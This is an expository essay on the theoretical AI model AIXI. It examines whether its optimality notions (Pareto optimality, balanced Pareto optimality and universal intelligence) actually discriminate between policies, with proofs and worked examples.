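# AIXI's Optimality Notions: Definitions That Yield Theorems but Fail to Discriminate

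## What AIXI is and why its optimality needs a definition

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act well in a world it knows nothing about in advance. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of how to predict data from an unknown source with sequential decision theory, which gives the best course of action when the probabilities are known. The model is meant to show what an agent should do if it had unlimited computation, and researchers still use it as a reference point for agents with limited computation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), which Hutter co-authored, places Universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence and describes that endpoint as theoretically well understood.

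AIXI should be good at something if it is to serve as a reference point. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter (2002) proved that a family of agents to which AIXI belongs is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other way of acting does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that every way of acting is Pareto optimal once the environments include all the computable ones, as AIXI's do. Both proofs are correct, but the second makes the first much less interesting, since even an agent that repeats one action forever is Pareto optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's "nice optimality results" before discussing the problems that a bad choice of starting beliefs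 can cause.

An optimality theorem about AIXI can provide almost no information about AIXI. How much it provides depends on the definition of optimality it uses, and judging these definitions requires understanding the model in some detail.

### The agent, the environment and value

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its rewards come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The *history*, $h$, is the record of all actions and percepts so far. There are finitely many possible actions and percepts, and every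 reward lies between 0 and 1.

A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing the agent's action after each history, possibly by assigning probabilities to actions. An *environment* $\nu$ gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the agent's action.

This setup assumes very little. Most research on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, deals with environments in which the latest observation contains everything relevant to what comes next. Here the next percept may depend on the entire past. The environment may also contain *traps*, parts the agent cannot leave once it enters. The one real restriction is that the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. This fits a chess program well but a robot rather badly, because a robot is a physical part of its world.

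The agent wants reward, but a sum of rewards over infinite time can be infinite, so the theory gives later rewards less weight. The commonest scheme is geometric discounting, where a reward $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as one now, for some fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The *value* of a policy in an environment is then its expected discounted reward, which Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write in this scaled form:

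$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k} r_{t+k}\,\Big|\,h\Big]$$

The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor in front keeps the value between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next 29 steps carry a little over 95% of the total weight, so later rewards have little effect on the value. Leike and Hutter allow any sequence of non-negative weights with a finite sum, including weights that fall to zero at the end of a fixed lifetime. For these general weights, we divide the weighted sum of rewards by the sum of the remaining weights. When there is no history, the value is that of the policy from its first step.

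*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a small example that shows most of the difficulties. There are two actions, left and right, and only the first choice matters. In one environment, $\nu_L$, going left leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 at every step, and going right leads to "hell", where it is always 0. In the other, $\nu_R$, the two are swapped. Heaven and hell are both traps that the agent cannot leave.

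| First move | Value in $\nu_L$ | Value in $\nu_R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |
| Left with probability $p$, otherwise right | $p$ | $1-p$ |

The last row covers the values of every policy, because the agent's actions after the first step don't affect its rewards. The two values always add up to 1.

### A prior over every computable environment

A Bayesian agent that doesn't know its environment starts with a class of possible environments and weights each by how plausible it is before any evidence. It then acts to do well on the weighted average. The designer must still choose the class and the weights.

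AIXI's class of environments is, in effect, the set of all computable environments. Strictly, it is slightly larger, because it also includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. In his 2002 paper, Hutter assumes that the environment has some structure a computer program could capture. He rejects including every possible environment because that leads at best to negative results. The class is infinite but countable, so every member can have a positive weight while the total stays finite.

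The weights come from *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and halts. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A string of a million random coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because no much shorter program prints it. For an environment $\nu$, $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest description from which a computer can work out the probabilities in $\nu$.

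Which program is shortest depends on the programming language. The theory sets the language by choosing a *reference machine*, a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program for any other computer. Changing the reference machine can change the lengths, but for any two machines the difference in $K$ never exceeds a constant.

No program computes $K$. One can run all programs in parallel and keep the shortest one that has printed $x$ so far, and this estimate never gets worse. But a shorter program may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will halt with output $x$.

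AIXI's standard prior gives each environment the weight $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 10. Hutter presents this as a formal version of Occam's razor. The weights sum to at most 1 because no valid program is the beginning of another. Leike and Hutter use the term *universal prior* more broadly, for any set of weights that is positive on every environment in the class and sums to at most 1. Each reference machine gives one such prior with weights $2^{-K}$, and there are infinitely many others.

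The weighted average of all the environments is the *mixture*, written $\xi$:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

The probability that the mixture assigns to a sequence of percepts, given the agent's actions, is the weighted average of the probabilities under the individual environments. The value of a policy in the mixture is the same weighted average of its values in the environments, $V^\pi_\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu$. As the history grows, Bayes' rule raises or lowers each environment's weight according to the probability it assigned to the observed percepts. A deterministic environment that would have produced different percepts gets weight zero.

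AIXI is any policy with the highest possible value in this mixture after every history. Write $Q^*_\xi(h,a)$ for the best value that an agent can still get in the mixture if it takes action $a$ now. Then

$$\pi^*_\xi(h) = \arg\max_a Q^*_\xi(h,a).$$

To find that action, the agent looks ahead through all possible futures, averaging over what the environment might return and maximising over its own possible replies. If two actions tie, the agent can take either, so there can be more than one AIXI even for a single prior.

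Suppose the class held only the two heaven-and-hell environments, and the shortest program for $\nu_L$ were three bits shorter than the one for $\nu_R$. Their weights would be in the ratio 8 to 1, or 8/9 and 1/9 when scaled to sum to 1. A policy that goes left with probability $p$ has value $\frac{8}{9}p + \frac{1}{9}(1-p)$ in the mixture, so the best policy always goes left and has value 8/9. The agent then receives 1 if the environment is $\nu_L$ and 0 if it is $\nu_R$. It learns which one it is in from its first reward, when it can no longer change the outcome.

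AIXI is not computable. Leike shows in his thesis that it is not even limit computable, meaning that no program can produce, for each history, a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action. For any chosen margin, however, some policy whose value in the mixture is within that margin of AIXI's is limit computable. This practical obstacle is separate from the question of optimality, because even with unlimited computation we would still have to specify what AIXI's choices are best at.

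### What "optimal" could mean

In a known environment, the optimal policy is the one with the highest value. Someone who knows the rules and odds of blackjack can in principle work it out. Hutter contrasts this with driving a car in the real world, where the theory for known environments fails. The best policy for the true environment still exists, but he calls it infeasible because following it requires knowing the environment in advance.

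Optimality can't mean being best in all the environments at once, because the heaven-and-hell example shows that no single policy can be. The best value in each of its two environments is 1, but no policy's values in the two add up to more than 1. This is true for any agent design and any amount of computing power.

The demand fails badly for agents, which is a little surprising because it nearly succeeds for prediction. A predictor has no influence on the sequence it observes, so a wrong guess adds only one error and gives the predictor information about the sequence. Hutter's 2003 introduction gives an error bound for a predictor that uses Solomonoff's mixture. If the sequence is deterministic and has a complexity of 20 bits, the predictor makes at most about 28 errors in total. Hutter could fairly say that, computation aside, sequence prediction has a universal solution, and he hoped for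 something similar for agents.

Traps are one reason the guarantee doesn't carry over. Hutter's second example shows that it weakens even without them. One of $N$ actions always earns a reward of 1, and the others always earn 0. The agent can only try them one at a time, so for any policy there is an environment in which it fails $N-1$ times before finding the right action. If it takes 20 bits to single out that action, the agent can make about a million errors, compared with 28 for the predictor. Any error bound that depends only on complexity must therefore grow exponentially with it.

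Hutter himself concluded that "we cannot have a proof if we don't know what to prove". Unusually, his text states its main claim, that he expects AIXI to be "universally optimal", before looking for a precise definition. He describes the sections that follow as, in a sense, an attempt to define the claim more rigorously and to support it.

He also considered regarding AIXI as optimal by construction. Statisticians do something similar with slot machines of unknown payout. They assume a uniform prior over the payout rates, maximise expected winnings under it, and widely regard the result as optimal. AIXI has the highest value in its mixture because Hutter defined it that way. But that value is an average under chosen weights, and in the example above an agent with an average of 8/9 could still remain in hell forever.

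Other definitions ask for something different. Leike's thesis collects eight candidates:

- **Maximal reward:** the policy receives a reward of 1 at every step.
- **Optimal policy:** it has the highest possible value in the true environment after every history.
- **Pareto optimality:** no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.
- **Balanced Pareto optimality:** no other policy has a higher prior-weighted average value.
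- **Bayes optimality:** it has the highest possible value in some mixture after every history.
- **Probably approximately correct:** with high probability, its value stays within a small margin of the best after a number of steps that depends only on the margin and the probability.
- **Asymptotic optimality:** its value approaches the best still achievable from the agent's current position.
- **Sublinear regret:** the total reward it loses against the best policy in hindsight grows more slowly than time.

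Hutter's 2002 paper also defines a *self-optimizing* policy as one whose average reward approaches the best achievable average in every environment of the class as its lifetime grows.

### Degenerate definitions

A definition of optimality should separate some policies from others. A *degenerate* definition fails to do so in one of three ways: every policy satisfies it, no policy satisfies it, or the choice of a free parameter determines which policies satisfy it. The third is like a ranking of cities whose compiler sets the weights for rent, weather and nightlife so that a chosen city wins. Leike and Hutter use the words "trivial", "impossible" and "subjective" for faults of these kinds.

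A definition that fails to discriminate between policies can still be consistent, and theorems about it can still be true. Whether it discriminates depends on which policies are compared and over which class of environments. For example, Pareto optimality over a class with a single environment picks out exactly the policies with the highest value in that environment. Whether it distinguishes between policies over AIXI's class has to be checked for that class.

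A definition can have a free parameter and still be useful. Whether a flat is "affordable" depends on the tenant's income, but the word is still meaningful because the income is a fact about the tenant. A free parameter becomes a problem when changing it can produce almost any verdict and nothing outside the definition determines its value. For AIXI, the parameter is the prior, or the reference machine behind it. Mathematical proof can establish how much the verdicts depend on this parameter, but whether anything could determine its value is a harder question.

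"Degenerate" in this sense is easy to confuse with Imre Lakatos's term "degenerating" from the philosophy of science. Lakatos called a research programme degenerating when its successive theories only catch up with known facts and no longer correctly predict new ones. Showing this takes a historical record, whereas a definition is degenerate or not from the day someone writes it down, even if the proof takes thirteen years to arrive. Neither fault implies the other, so a successful research programme can still contain a definition that excludes nothing.

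## Pareto optimality: a standard that every policy meets

Pareto optimality comes from economics. A way of sharing things is Pareto optimal if no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose four people share a cake and each wants as much as possible. Any division that hands out the whole cake is Pareto optimal, even one that gives it all to one person, because a bigger slice for anyone has to come from someone else's. The standard only rules out divisions that leave some of the cake undistributed.

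For agents, environments take the place of the people and value takes the place of the cake. A policy $\tilde\pi$ *dominates* a policy $\pi$ in a class of environments $\mathcal{M}$ if

$$V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu \ge V^{\pi}_\nu \text{ for every } \nu \in \mathcal{M}, \quad\text{and}\quad V^{\tilde\pi}_\rho > V^{\pi}_\rho \text{ for at least one } \rho \in \mathcal{M}.$$

A policy is Pareto optimal in $\mathcal{M}$ if no policy dominates it. Suppose that there are only two environments, and only three policies to choose from:

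| Policy | Value in $\nu_1$ | Value in $\nu_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |

B dominates C, so C is not Pareto optimal. A and B are both Pareto optimal because each does better than the other in one environment. To choose between them, we have to decide how much each environment matters. If $\nu_1$ has weight $w$ and $\nu_2$ has weight $1-w$, A's average is $0.2 + 0.7w$ and B's is 0.5, so A has the higher average when $w$ exceeds 3/7. C is never the best choice under any weights. Pareto optimality is modestly useful here because it rules out the one policy that nobody has a reason to pick.

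### Hutter's proof for AIXI

A policy designed for the true environment can beat AIXI there, but Hutter points out that it probably does worse in other environments. He asks whether any policy dominates AIXI, and his proof that none does takes a single line. Suppose that some policy $\pi$ did dominate AIXI, written $\pi^*_\xi$. Then

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi} \;=\; \sum_\nu w_\nu V^{\pi}_\nu \;>\; \sum_\nu w_\nu V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\nu \;=\; V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\xi \;\ge\; V^{\pi}_\xi .$$

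Reading from left to right:

1. The first equality holds because value is linear in the environment: a policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the environments.
2. The strict inequality comes from the assumption. Every term on the left is at least as large as its counterpart on the right, and one is larger. That environment has a positive weight, so the whole sum is larger too.
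3. The second equality is linearity again, applied to AIXI.
4. The last inequality holds because AIXI, by definition, has the highest possible value in the mixture.

The chain makes $V^\pi_\xi$ greater than itself, so no such policy exists.

The positive weights are essential. Suppose two policies have values (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) in two environments, and the second environment has a weight of zero. Both policies then have the highest value in the mixture, yet the second dominates the first.

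The proof uses only linearity and positive weights, and nothing about programs, complexity or learning. Hutter notes that the result holds with "no conditions at all imposed" on the class of environments, and it holds for every choice of positive weights. A Bayesian agent that considers only three slot machines is Pareto optimal over those three machines for the same reason that AIXI is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. Hutter also proves a version of the result that holds after any history, using the same argument with the updated weights in place of the original ones.

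He wrote that Pareto optimality should count as "a necessary condition for an agent aiming to be optimal", but that it is not enough. A policy that does much better than another in many environments and slightly worse in a few does not dominate it, although in practice we might well prefer the first. The same paper therefore introduces balanced Pareto optimality, a stronger notion that compares weighted averages.

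### Adding one more environment

A necessary condition is useful if some candidates fail it. C failed it above, but it stops failing if we add a third environment in which A and B get nothing and C gets the maximum:

| Policy | Value in $\nu_1$ | Value in $\nu_2$ | Value in $\nu_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

Now no policy dominates any other, so C is Pareto optimal even though it is still worse than B in both of the original environments. This holds however implausible $\nu_3$ is, because the definition doesn't use weights. If $\nu_3$ has a weight of 0.001 and the other two share the rest equally, the averages are about 0.549 for A, 0.500 for B and 0.401 for C. C would have the highest average only if $\nu_3$ had at least about 13% of the weight.

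Pareto optimality usually excludes fewer policies as the class of environments grows, and AIXI's class is very large. Adding an environment can stop one policy from dominating another. It can make one policy dominate another only if the two had exactly the same value in every environment of the old class.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's class

Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI's class always contains an environment that serves the same role as $\nu_3$. They start with any deterministic policy $\pi$, however bad, and suppose that another policy $\tilde\pi$ dominates it.

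Since $\tilde\pi$ has a higher value in at least one environment, there must be some history $h$ that both policies can produce and after which they choose different actions. Take the shortest such history, and let $k$ be the time step at which their actions differ. Some of the rewards from step $k$ onwards must have positive weight, since otherwise the difference in behaviour could not affect the value.

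We can build an environment $\mu$ around that point. For the first $k-1$ steps, $\mu$ returns the percepts recorded in $h$, whatever the agent does. If the agent takes the same action as $\pi$ at step $k$, $\mu$ returns a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Otherwise, the reward is 0 forever.

**The environment $\mu$ is computable.** A program for $\mu$ only has to store a finite list of percepts and one action. It does not have to compute $\pi$ in general, so the construction works even when $\pi$ is incomputable.

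**Compare the values.** The two policies act alike for the first $k-1$ steps and collect the same rewards. After that $\pi$ gets everything and $\tilde\pi$ gets nothing. Writing $\Gamma_k$ for the sum of the discount weights from step $k$ onwards, we have

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} - V^{\tilde\pi}_{\mu} = \frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_1} > 0 .$$

With geometric discounting this difference is $\gamma^{k-1}$, so for $\gamma = 0.9$ and policies that part at the fifth step it is about 0.66.

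The rival therefore does worse than $\pi$ in $\mu$. Since $\mu$ belongs to the class, the rival does not dominate $\pi$. The proof holds for any deterministic $\pi$, so every deterministic policy is Pareto optimal.

Leike and Hutter call environments like $\mu$ "buddy environments", because they reward one policy and punish its rivals. A policy generally needs many of them, because a rival might act differently only after percepts that a given buddy never returns, and then both policies earn the same reward in that buddy. The class of all computable environments contains a buddy for every policy against every rival.

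Many of these buddies have almost no weight in the mixture. If the percepts in $h$ amount to a thousand random bits, the shortest description of $\mu$ is also about a thousand bits long, and the standard prior gives it a weight of roughly $2^{-1000}$. Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the size of the weight, so $\mu$ counts as much as any other environment in the mixture.

With geometric discounting, the argument also works for a milder $\mu$ without permanent punishment. This $\mu$ gives a reward of 1 at step $k$ for taking $\pi$'s action, 0 for any other action, and 0 at every later step, whatever the agent does. The difference in value shrinks to the weight of a single step, about 0.066 in the numerical example, but it is still positive. So although traps cause much of the trouble elsewhere in the theory, restricting the class to environments in which the agent can recover from its mistakes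 would not make Pareto optimality distinguish between policies.

### Randomised policies and finite-state environments

In his thesis, Leike extended the theorem to policies that choose actions at random. Two such policies may never be certain to take different actions, but if they differ at $h$, $\pi$ takes some action with a higher probability than its rival does. The buddy rewards that action. For example, if $\pi$ goes left at the first step with probability 0.6 and the rival with probability 0.5, an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever for going left gives them values of 0.6 and 0.5.

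The environment in the thesis checks only the action at step $k$, which leaves a small gap in the proof. For example, two agents could each toss a coin to choose between left and right at the first step, after which one repeats its first action at the second step and the other switches. They behave differently, but each goes left at the second step half the time, so an environment whose rewards depend only on that step's action gives them the same value. The gap is easy to close by having $\mu$ give reward 1 only to an agent that took all the actions recorded in $h$ and then the rewarded one, so the theorem still holds.

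The thesis also shows that the class only needs to contain every environment whose probabilities a program can compute outright, not those it can only approximate from below. Both the 2015 paper and the thesis note that $\mu$ has only finitely many internal states. For a deterministic policy, it needs one state for each step of the replay, one for permanent reward and one for permanent punishment. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal even in the class of all finite-state environments, a tiny part of what AIXI considers possible.

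### Where the notion still excludes something

Every policy is Pareto optimal here because the class of environments is so rich that, for any history and any action, some environment in it rewards taking that action after that history. In a narrower class, Pareto optimality can still distinguish sensibly between policies.

Take Hutter's example in which one action always earns a reward of 1 and the others always earn 0, with three actions and $\gamma = 0.9$. The class contains three environments, one for each action that might be the right one. Compare a stubborn agent, which takes action 1 forever, with two agents that search until they find the action that pays:

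| Policy | Action 1 pays | Action 2 pays | Action 3 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Try 1, then 2, then 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Try 3, then 2, then 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The agent that starts its search with action 1 dominates the stubborn one. Neither search order dominates the other, which seems right, because the description of the class doesn't favour any action. Pareto optimality therefore rules out the stubborn agent's obviously wasteful policy here, while the choice between search orders depends on the prior.

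In AIXI's class, the agent that switches to action 2 after its first failure does not Pareto dominate the stubborn agent. The class includes an environment in which the first reward is always 0, and every later reward is 1 if the agent's second action is action 1 and 0 otherwise. The stubborn agent has a value of 0.9 there, while the switching agent has a value of 0.

Calling AIXI Pareto optimal, as *Quantum AIXI* (2025) does in its summary of the classical theory, therefore doesn't distinguish it from any other policy. Genewein and colleagues instead define "the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal" as achieving the highest average reward under the universal prior. This property excludes some policies, but it depends on the prior.

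### Does the same thing happen in prediction?

Hutter proved a similar theorem for predictors in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*. The predictor uses a weighted mixture of the sources in a class to predict a sequence of symbols from an unknown source. No other predictor does at least as well for every source in the class and better for at least one. This holds when performance is measured by the expected number of errors, the expected loss from acting on the predictions, the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, or the relative entropy between them. It fails for some other measures, including the sum of absolute differences between the probabilities. For errors and losses, the proof is the one Hutter gave for agents, with the inequalities reversed because lower loss is better.

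For squared differences he proved the stronger result that a predictor doing at least as well as the mixture for every source must give exactly the same probabilities. In his view, the Pareto results emphasise "the distinctiveness of Bayes-mixture strategies".

In a small class, Pareto optimality does separate the mixture from some other predictors. Suppose the source is one of two coins, which land heads with probability 0.4 and 0.6. A predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.9 is further from both coins than one that gives 0.6, so the second dominates the first. The Pareto optimal predictions for a single toss are those from 0.4 to 0.6, and a mixture of the two coins always falls in that range. But a class of every computable source includes a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, and 0.9 is the best prediction for that coin. A similar argument applies to every other probability,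 so Pareto optimality excludes none of them.

The argument about buddy environments then carries over, at least for performance over a fixed number of steps. Given a predictor and a rival, we take the shortest sequence of symbols after which they give different probabilities. We then build a source that produces this sequence and, until the last step that counts, uses rational probabilities as close as we like to the predictor's. A finite table describes this source, so it is computable. The two predictors do equally well until their probabilities differ. From then on, the first nearly matches the source, while the rival's probabilities are off by a fixed amount on at least one step. The rival therefore does not dominate the first predictor.

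The argument is even shorter for counting errors. Consider all the binary sequences of length $n$. At each step, any predictor guesses wrong on exactly half of them, because for every possible past, half of the sequences continue with 0 and half with 1. For $n = 3$ there are eight sequences, and every predictor makes 12 errors on them in total. A predictor can therefore make fewer errors on one sequence only by making more on another. In the same paper, Hutter calls an average of this kind "a sort of No-Free-Lunch theorem", but he uses it to prove a lower bound on errors. He also remarks that in search and optimisation every algorithm is Pareto optimal.

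Admissibility, a closely related notion in statistics, is weak in the same way. An estimator that returns 7 whatever the data is typically admissible, because no other estimator does better when the true value is 7.

Pareto optimality's weakness is less of a problem in sequence prediction because Solomonoff's predictor also has an error bound. A predictor that always guesses 0 is Pareto optimal over all computable sources, and so is Solomonoff's. But on a sequence of all ones, the constant predictor is wrong at every step, while the bound limits Solomonoff's to a small number of errors. AIXI has no comparably strong bound to distinguish it from other policies.

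## Balanced Pareto optimality and universal intelligence: one quantity under three names

Pareto optimality ignores the weights of environments, which is why a very implausible environment can save a bad policy. Balanced Pareto optimality, the stronger notion from Hutter's 2002 paper, brings the weights back in. A policy $\pi$ is balanced Pareto optimal in a class $\mathcal{M}$ with weights $w_\nu$ if, for every rival policy $\tilde\pi$,

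$$\sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu \left( V^{\pi}_\nu - V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu \right) \ge 0 .$$

Each bracket is $\pi$'s lead over the rival in one environment, and it is negative where the rival does better. A rival can do better in many environments without disqualifying $\pi$, as long as its weighted gains don't exceed its weighted losses.

In the earlier class, where one of three actions always gives reward, Pareto optimality ruled out always taking action 1 but did not rank trying the actions in the order 1, 2, 3 against trying them in reverse. Suppose the environment where action 1 gives reward has weight 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weighted average values are 0.5 for always taking action 1, 0.9275 for the order 1, 2, 3 and 0.88 for the reverse, so balanced Pareto optimality rules out the reverse order too. With equal weights, the two orders tie at about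 0.903.

### From a survey of definitions to a formula

The same weighted average later became a definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would apply to any machine, however unlike a human. They started from ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists. David Wechsler wrote of the ability to act purposefully and deal effectively with the environment, and Robert Sternberg of skill in achieving whatever one wants to attain in life. In these definitions, Legg and Hutter repeatedly found an individual who interacts with an environment, succeeds or fails at some goal, and can't know everything about the situation in advance. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

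They then defined each part of that sentence mathematically. The goal became a reward signal, because we can't assume that a machine, any more than a dog, will understand spoken instructions. The wide range of environments became all computable environments. Combining infinitely many results into one number then required giving some environments more weight than others.

For the weights they used Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person answers 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the next. Simple environments therefore get more weight, and the *universal intelligence* of a policy is

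$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu} .$$

Because the measure is an average, an intelligent agent can sometimes fail. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?", handing over the note after each yes and keeping it after each no. By the 13th note any sensible player says yes, and the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, since it was most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

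The 2007 formula differs in some details from the one that Leike and Hutter analysed. It covers only environments whose probabilities a program can compute outright, and it has no explicit discounting. Instead, it requires that the total reward in any environment never exceed 1. Legg and Hutter had considered a discount factor and rejected it because they wanted a single definition of intelligence, without a free parameter. The reference machine behind $K$ remained as one. Leike and Hutter use discounted values, AIXI's slightly larger class and any universal prior:

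$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V^{\pi}_\nu .$$

The subscript $\xi$ is a reminder that the score depends on the prior.

### Why the three notions coincide

Leike connects these ideas in two short propositions. The first is that a policy's universal intelligence is its value in the mixture at the start, before any history:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu = V^\pi_\xi .$$

The first equality is the definition of universal intelligence, and the second follows from linearity, which Hutter also used to prove that AIXI is Pareto optimal.

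The second proposition is that a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the highest possible universal intelligence. To see this, split the sum in the definition of balanced Pareto optimality:

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu \left( V^{\pi}_\nu - V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu \right) = V^{\pi}_\xi - V^{\tilde\pi}_\xi = \Upsilon_\xi(\pi) - \Upsilon_\xi(\tilde\pi).$$

The left side is at least zero for every rival exactly when no rival scores higher. Balanced Pareto optimality, maximal universal intelligence and the highest initial value in the mixture are therefore the same property.

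AIXI has the highest value in its mixture after every history, including the empty one, so it maximises the score "per definition", as Genewein and colleagues write. An agent can also achieve the maximum score without satisfying AIXI's full definition. Suppose it copies AIXI as long as its own past actions match AIXI's, but would act foolishly after any other history. Those other histories never arise, so its score is the same as AIXI's.

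### Is the optimality claim a tautology?

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. AIXI is, by definition, a policy with the highest value in the mixture.
2. A policy's universal intelligence is its value in the mixture.
3. So "AIXI has maximal universal intelligence" means only that a policy with the highest value in the mixture has the highest value in the mixture.
4. This would be true however badly AIXI behaved, so it gives us no reason to think that AIXI behaves well.

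The first two premises are beyond dispute. The third omits a mathematical result, that a best policy exists. This isn't always true. If an agent could name any positive whole number $n$ and receive a reward of $1 - 1/n$, every policy would have a better one. Leike notes that bounded rewards, discount weights with a finite sum, and finitely many actions and percepts guarantee a best policy. This result is useful, but it doesn't show whether the best policy under this measure is any good.

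The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. The step is supported by the fact that the proof works for any class and any positive weights, so the theorem doesn't distinguish sensible weights from foolish ones. AIXI itself can also score close to the minimum under a different universal prior. But the step goes too far if we have a separate reason to think that value in the mixture is worth having, because the theorem then identifies an agent that has as much of it as possible.

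**Independent motivation.** Legg and Hutter's survey argues that if their informal definition is reasonable and each step of the formalisation holds, then the formula describes something we can reasonably call intelligence. We can judge that argument on its merits, but the measure was not developed independently of AIXI. Legg and Hutter explain that they derived it from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) likewise lists both the informal definitions and AIXI theory among the measure's sources. The match between AIXI and the measure is therefore not the kind of evidence we would have if two groups had arrived at them separately.

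A bigger problem is that the survey doesn't support the weights. None of the ten definitions mentions simplicity, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that people don't usually mention Occam's razor when they define intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their effort to tie intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as grounds for the formula. Without the weights, the survey supports at most the claim that the most intelligent agent is a Bayesian one with some prior. That agent's actions can depend heavily on which prior it has.

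A theorem with a one-line proof can still be important if the work went into the definitions, as the mathematician Michael Spivak remarked of Stokes' theorem. If a city builds its fire station wherever the average drive to a fire is shortest, then the chosen site trivially has the shortest average drive. But the city made substantive decisions when it chose to minimize the average drive rather than the longest one, and when it chose how much weight to give each district. Similarly, someone who accepted Legg and Hutter's standard before hearing of AIXI would learn from the theorem which agent meets it.

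This seems right to me as a defence of the definition, but it doesn't rely on the theorem. The proof gives no reason to accept a simplicity-weighted average as the right standard. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, raise a similar doubt when they list the theory's shortcomings. They note that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for systems that are useful in ours.

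**Bounds on rivals.** Once the weights are fixed, balanced Pareto optimality limits how much any other policy can gain over AIXI. Suppose a rival does worse than AIXI in only one environment, $\lambda$, by an amount $\Delta$. Hutter shows that its gain in any other environment $\eta$ is then at most

$$\frac{w_\lambda}{w_\eta}\,\Delta = 2^{K(\eta) - K(\lambda)}\,\Delta .$$

If $\lambda$ takes 10 bits to describe and the rival loses 0.01 there, it can gain at most 0.32 in $\eta$ if $\eta$ takes 15 bits, and about 0.0003 if $\eta$ takes 5. This holds even if the rival's designer knew all about $\eta$. So a policy can't improve on AIXI in a simple environment without losing a lot of value in other environments.

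The bound quickly becomes useless for more complex environments. At 30 bits the factor is about a million, which limits the rival's gain to about 10,000, but no value can exceed 1 anyway. If a specialist beats AIXI by 0.5 in an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, its weighted losses elsewhere need only add up to $0.5 \times 2^{-1000}$. Many of the tasks we care about probably take far more than 30 bits to describe, so these bounds do little to limit how far a specialist could outperform AIXI on them.

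### What earns a high score

Legg and Hutter illustrate the measure by ranking some simple agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue plays excellent chess but gets a very low score, because it can do nothing else and chess is only one environment with a small weight. An agent that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, should score higher. Remembering two steps instead of one helps in environments that reward alternating between two actions, and looking further ahead helps where a reward takes time to arrive. For example, an agent at a playground slide can rest at the bottom for a small reward at each step, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over two steps, climbing and sliding brings more than five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that looks only one step ahead never climbs. Legg and Hutter argue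 for these rankings informally and concede that more complex agents are usually difficult to compare.

No policy can score exactly 0 or 1, because the class contains a heaven in which every reward is 1 and a hell in which every reward is 0, whatever the agent does. If each has a weight of 0.01, all scores lie between 0.01 and 0.99.

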